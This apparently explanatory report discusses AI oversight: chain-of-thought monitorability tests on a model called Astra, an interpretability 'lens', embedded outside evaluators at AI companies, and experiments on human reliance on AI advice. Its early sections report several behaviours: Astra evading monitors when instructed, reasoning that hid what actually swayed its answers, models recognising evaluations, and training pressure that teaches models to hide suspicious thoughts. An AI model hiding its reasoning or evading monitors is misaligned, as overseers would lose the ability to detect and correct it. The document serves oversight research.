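The evidence on that last point has become less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. As models improve, they can do tasks without written reasoning that once required it.

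OpenAI also measured monitorability directly. Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer or which steps it had taken to solve a problem. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

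A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most reasoning lengths. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains, some of them nearly empty. Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra wrote longer chains, but not in every case. On some health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. The hints in Chen's experiment had a similar effect. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of this gain to quirks of the tests.

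OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI released Astra because it broke safety and security rules less often than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol. This result is encouraging, but some of the flags depend on the kind of monitoring that the report describes as weaker.

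How developers grade a model during training also affects whether its chain of thought is honest. A grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader reads the chain of thought and penalises suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them without changing what it does. Developers who want an honest chain of thought therefore try to hide it from graders. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra. That statement doesn't cover indirect pressure. A grader that sees only the final answer can still affect the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both.

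OpenAI does not blame the new architecture for Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is still looking for the cause. It calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research and says it will not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model behaves well outside its training. It did not say what the limit is, and an outside evaluator would need a number to tell whether OpenAI had kept this promise.

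### What researchers can read inside a model

If written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will have to rely more on inspecting the network itself. Interpretability researchers try to translate a model's internal numbers into terms that people understand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given point in a model's processing, it lists the words that the model is disposed to say then or later.

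For each layer, the researchers made a small change to the internal state and calculated how this would alter the network's final state. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. To read a state h from the middle of the network, they use J in place of all the remaining layers:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for converting its final state into scores for words, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The averaging identifies what a state generally inclines the model to say across prompts.

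When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or a possible planted instruction in a search result. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in safety tests, which suggests that the model had recognised it was being tested. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code.

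These words seem to contribute to the model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the part of the internal state that the J-lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. *J-Space*, an explanatory article from Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's models.

But a list of words doesn't explain a model's behavior. If "fake" appears during a test, an observer still doesn't know whether the model would have behaved differently without that suspicion. The basic method finds only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it an "imperfect tool" and find that it misses most of a model's processing. A readout with nothing suspicious in it therefore doesn't prove that the model is behaving well,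 and neither does a clean chain of thought. Training a model to produce reassuring readouts might also make them unreliable as evidence.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hoped that interpretability methods would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The J-lens could give investigators good leads, but it doesn't yet meet that standard.

### Evaluators inside the companies

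All these methods need access that only the developer can grant. Outside testers have often had a few days with a finished model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought on only two of those days. In 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

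Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model just before release could not have caught it, even with more time. Besides earlier access, evaluators need to see how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access inside the companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies and other leading developers signed an accord at the White House promising to use independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what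 outsiders see and publish.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for the two best-documented teams differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
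| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Code, data, training results and unfinished models relevant to agreed questions |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, and material OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
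| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |

The details about staff and access come partly from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that one of the questions for Apollo is whether people could detect reasoning aimed at undermining a model's safeguards. Astra's results made this question more urgent.

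Anthropic by default withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators might also work for competitors. The architecture determines how much reasoning can happen between written words, so METR might be unable to establish this for itself. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, but the company decides when they do.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also engaged METR to examine alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce to look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire to study models' internals during training. OpenAI presents this work as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of Altman's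 pledge. He also quotes a restriction that stops Apollo from publishing what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

### What outsiders have found, and what they can do about it

It is useful to have outsiders check a developer's argument as well as its model. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers AI that automates research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk.

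During the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers found several weaknesses in its monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that the company could redact. The new arrangements allow more disclosure than the pilot did.

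None of the published terms lets an evaluator block a release. Evaluators can warn the company, publish their findings and object to redactions, but the company decides what to do. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders. No such authority backs METR, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

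The evaluators' independence also varies. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its reviews, though companies provide access and computing resources. Anthropic will pay Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, to evaluate its models. Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* compare this to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to regulate instead. An auditor who wants more business from a client has a reason to be lenient, and the public can't easily tell whether that has affected a report.

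Amodei had himself called for binding rules in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, a government agency could block dangerous models, and developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that the proposal also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent companies from choosing a lenient one. This would address the main weakness of the present arrangements, though the agency would need staff who understand the models well enough to use its power sensibly.

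For now, courts have more power over the companies than the evaluators do. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over evidence that an invited evaluator can only request, but courts usually act after something has gone wrong.

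## Design principles meant to keep people in control

A loan officer who has a minute to decide whether to accept an AI's suggestion depends on what the system's designers have built, because an outside evaluator at the AI company can't help her in that time. The main proposals are previews, explanations, pauses, records, and a sensible division of cases between people and machines. Researchers have tested some of these, mostly on paid online participants doing simple tasks. Explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice. Making people think before they accepted advice helped more, but when the AI was wrong, they still did worse than people who had no AI.

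### Control and automation as separate scales

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The levels of driving automation follow the same pattern. On such a scale, each increase in automation reduces the person's control.

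Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that trade-off. He puts human control and automation on separate scales and advises designers to aim high on both for most complex tasks:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Phone camera, lift |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

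A phone camera sets focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, but the user can preview the picture and tap the screen to move the focus. With such a preview, Shneiderman's colleague might well have noticed that the camera was focusing on the poster behind the speakers.

Shneiderman also applies the scales to pumps that give patients painkillers after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, so it has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that chose doses from sensor readings would be more automated, but sensors cannot measure the patient's pain. He prefers a pump that uses machine learning to choose a suitable dose and lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more. The pump would prevent overdoses and explain the limit, while staff in a control centre monitored hundreds of pumps.

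His advice gives a designer several things to build:

- a preview of the result, and a display of progress while the system works
- small steps that the user can reverse
- an override, like the one that lets firefighters take over a lift
- interlocks that block dangerous actions, such as reversing a jet's thrust before the wheels are on the ground
- an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that covers near misses as well as failures
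- independent review by bodies such as regulators, insurers and accident investigators

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without design principles meant to keep people in control. Its automatic control system could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. The manual did not describe the system, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) distinguishes the risk of this kind of over-automation from the risk of over-control, where people do too much by hand.

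### When the system outpaces its user

A lift easily combines high automation with high human control, because the passenger only chooses the floor. She can tell at once whether the lift has gone to the right one, and a mistake wastes only a minute. An AI agent, by contrast, can produce more in response to one instruction than its user has time to read, and some of its actions may be irreversible. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that direct supervision is impossible because autonomous systems act faster than people can react and often decide in ways people can't follow. They still want people to keep the final authority over important decisions.

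Shneiderman accepts that airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons leave no time for human control, and asks for extensive testing and monitoring instead. But in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2021), he writes that no weapon should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong. These positions are compatible only if deciding when to switch a weapon on can count as human control.

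He also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. Without them, a company can claim that its product offers high human control because it has a stop button. He expected full autonomy in cars to give way to designs with more human control, but so far Waymo's record on ordinary crashes is evidence against that prediction.

Previews and overrides therefore work best when the user can judge the result quickly and undo it. The objection applies less to audit trails and independent review, because investigators can spend months examining a decision that a system made in a millisecond. These measures also help trace a failure to the people responsible, but only after the harm has occurred. In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman finds a national safety board for algorithms appealing but thinks it more realistic to strengthen the agencies that already investigate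 accidents in each industry.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Explanations are supposed to help people notice when an AI's reasoning makes no sense. In several early experiments, people made better decisions when they saw explanations of the AI's answers, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them notice bad reasoning. The AI was much better at the tasks than the people were, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

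In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. Some had no help, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, which for reviews consisted of highlighted words or phrases.

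On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88 per cent, which is no real difference. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was right, explanations tended to make people more accurate. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, though not on the book reviews. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a short argument for every possible answer, so the AI could give a plausible argument for a wrong one. This may help explain why accuracy fell, since people who find an argument persuasive have little reason to keep looking for its flaw.

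Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, it also presented the case for its second choice. People then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure of, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Together with Vaccaro and colleagues' broader analysis, these results are fairly strong evidence against relying on explanations to catch errors. But they mainly concern explanations that, unlike a formal proof, nobody can fully check. The highlighted words in the review tasks, for example, came from a separate method that estimates which words affected the model's output. Explanations also have other uses, such as helping a borrower dispute a loan refusal.

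### Answering before seeing the advice

If people accept advice without thinking, a designer can make them think before the advice appears. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

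Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants either answered first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or could click a button to see it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
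| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to pause or choose more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But they still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's suggestion, and almost half followed it. The experiment supports this kind of forcing, but it does not show that making people answer first is the best version, because the three versions did not differ significantly.

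Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time without forcing and about 67 per cent with it. Forcing therefore seems to have improved people's answers when the AI was wrong but made them slightly worse when it was right. It is likely to help mainly where accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, as in cancer screening. The MASAI trial used a measure of this kind but did not test it separately.

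The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing raised the success rate when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoyed it more. The others improved only from 3 to 6 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient.

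### Cognitive surrender

People now often consult chatbots, which answer almost any question with confidence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting such an answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgment. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person hands over a sum but stays in charge of the reasoning.

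The two Wharton School researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others confidently but incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half the questions.

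In the first experiment, using the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot's answer was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time. On these figures, a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right on more than 37.5 per cent of such questions, so consulting one can be sensible. The worry is that people didn't notice when the chatbot's answers had misled them.

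Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that participants in the third experiment were far more likely to override a chatbot's wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and told after each question whether they were right. But a faulty chatbot still reduced their accuracy. People who trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability, or enjoyed thinking less were more likely to surrender to it.

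The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Payment alone may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. Feedback may matter more, since it lets people learn how often the AI errs. Bansal and colleagues also paid for accuracy and gave immediate feedback, which may partly explain why their participants and the AI did better together than either did alone.

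Immediate feedback is rare outside experiments. A radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a tumour, and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. An employer can give staff immediate feedback on some cases by mixing old ones with known outcomes into their work.

### Deciding only the cases the system is sure about

All these measures require a person to look at every case. Selective deferral instead lets the system decide the cases in which it is confident and sends the rest to a person, who decides them alone. Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases. It is wrong in 2 per cent of those and in 17 per cent of the other 200. A person is wrong in 8 per cent of cases in either group.

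| | Errors in the 800 confident cases | Errors in the other 200 | Total errors | Cases a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 | 34 | 50 | 0 |
| Person alone | 64 | 16 | 80 | 1,000 |
| AI decides 800, person decides 200 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 200 |

The combination makes 36 per cent fewer errors than the AI alone, and the person does a fifth of the work. The earlier calculation about reviewers supported the same conclusion.

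The result depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose it still makes 50 errors, but 32 are in the 800 confident cases and 18 are in the other 200. Sending those 200 cases to a person then reduces the total only from 50 errors to 48.

People must also do better than the AI on the cases it defers to them. A person who errs in 8 per cent of all cases may not, because a blurred scan is hard for people too. If the person errs in 20 per cent of the 200 deferred cases, the total rises to 56 errors, more than if the AI handled every case. The break-even rate is 17 per cent, the AI's own error rate on the deferred cases. Ideally, the system would defer a case whenever it is more likely than the person to get that case wrong, with some allowance for the cost of the person's time.

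Bansal and colleagues' data show that a model's confidence scores can be useful but need adjusting first. Their model's raw scores did not reliably reflect how often it was right, a common fault in neural networks, so they adjusted the scores using separate examples with known answers. They then split the 50 beer reviews in half by confidence. The AI got 1 of the 25 high-confidence reviews wrong and 7 of the 25 low-confidence ones. If people alone had judged the low-confidence reviews and erred at their usual rate of 18 per cent, the total would have been between five and six errors, or about 89 per cent accuracy. People achieved the same accuracy when they judged all 50 reviews with the AI's help. This comparison is hypothetical because the researchers did not test deferral, and the low-confidence reviews may have been harder for people too.

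The method's main weakness is confident mistakes, because nobody looks at those cases. An organisation can have experts check a random sample, but a small sample reveals little about the error rate. Among 40 of the 800 confident cases, it should expect 0.8 errors if the true rate is 2 per cent and 1.6 if it is 4 per cent, too small a difference to notice. After 20 such samples the expected totals are 16 and 32, which are much easier to tell apart. Experts can therefore check a system that handles thousands of cases a week by reviewing a small share of them, but that isn't possible for a rarely used system.

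Confidence also doesn't measure what is at stake. Liu and Xu would divide decisions by risk instead. The AI could act alone on routine tasks such as data entry, make proposals under supervision on moderately risky ones such as moderating online content, and only assist people with the most dangerous, such as controlling a surgical robot. Their rule, if applied strictly, would forbid automatic missile defence. The two methods combine well for most civilian work. A hospital could let a program clear the scans it is confident about and still require a doctor for every decision to operate.

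### Remedies for the overseers of agents

An AI agent is harder to oversee than a program that sorts scans, because its user has to follow many connected steps for hours. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this wears the user down, and they offer remedies for both developers and employers.

Developers would add pauses before important steps, when the agent might ask the user to record their own view, choose between several options, or say what evidence would change their mind. The agent would pause only for decisions that need judgment, and would present related changes together so that the user can see how they fit.

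Employers would enforce breaks, share long tasks between shifts, and rotate people between jobs or between work with and without AI. Overseers would regularly practise the agent's task without AI. Employers would plant known errors in the agent's work and treat a missed one as a sign that the overseer needs a break, a different task or more training. They would drop targets that reward volume.

Mitchell and colleagues collect these ideas from earlier research and did not run any experiments themselves. The evidence behind the ideas varies a good deal:

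- **Pauses.** Buçinca and colleagues tested answering first, waiting and asking for advice, but on single questions about meals. Nobody appears to have shown that the benefit survives a day of supervising an agent.
- **Rotation.** In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people watched an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took the automated task back for ten minutes noticed more of its later failures. This is encouraging, but the task was much simpler than following an agent's plan.
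- **Breaks.** Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which makes breaks plausible. The published results do not show whether a break restores attention.
- **Practice without AI.** The colonoscopy studies offer a reason to try it, but they did not test whether practice preserves skill.
- **Planted errors.** These measure attention directly, as Anthropic's experiment did, but measuring a lapse does not cure it.

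Two of the proposals are the researchers' own and have not been tested. One would track whether overseers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The other would track whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the overseers tire.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people to recognise when their attention is flagging. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which measures at the moment of decision reduced diagnostic errors more than such training did. These findings suggest a weakness in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias but does not require pauses or rotation.

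### What each measure costs

| Measure | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Previews and approvals | Time to read them, and slower work | The user |
| Audit trails and outside review | Storage, investigators' time and some privacy | The company, taxpayers, and people whose actions the log records |
| Explanations | Reading time, and sometimes more acceptance of wrong advice | The user, and people whose cases the AI gets wrong |
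| Answering first or waiting | Time, and some correct advice rejected | The user, and people whose cases the AI had right |
| Payment and feedback | Bonuses, and the work of establishing the right answers | The employer |
| Selective deferral | A harder caseload, and confident errors that nobody sees | Specialists, and the people those errors affect |
| Breaks, rotation and practice | Staff hours | The employer, or customers who wait longer |
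| Planted errors | Extra cases, and surveillance at work | The overseers |

Some of these drawbacks are easy to estimate. A 30-second wait before each of 120 daily decisions takes an hour a day. If AI doubles the number of cases someone can handle, working without it one day a week reduces weekly output by 10 per cent. Practising on live cases may also lead to worse decisions for the people concerned, so a clinic would do better to practise on old images, which takes only staff time.

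The loss of privacy from monitoring overseers is harder to estimate. An employer that records how long each overseer spends on a decision can use the figures to find tired people who need a break, or to dismiss slow ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that people may change how they work to improve their measurements. For example, an overseer who knows that the employer checks review times can wait before clicking "approve".

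Users may also resist the measures that work. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with the designs they preferred and trusted more. A company that sells software on user satisfaction therefore has a reason to leave out the pause. The patient whose tumour the program missed would have benefited most from the pause, but she does not choose the software, so the hospital would have to insist on it and give its radiologists time to use it.
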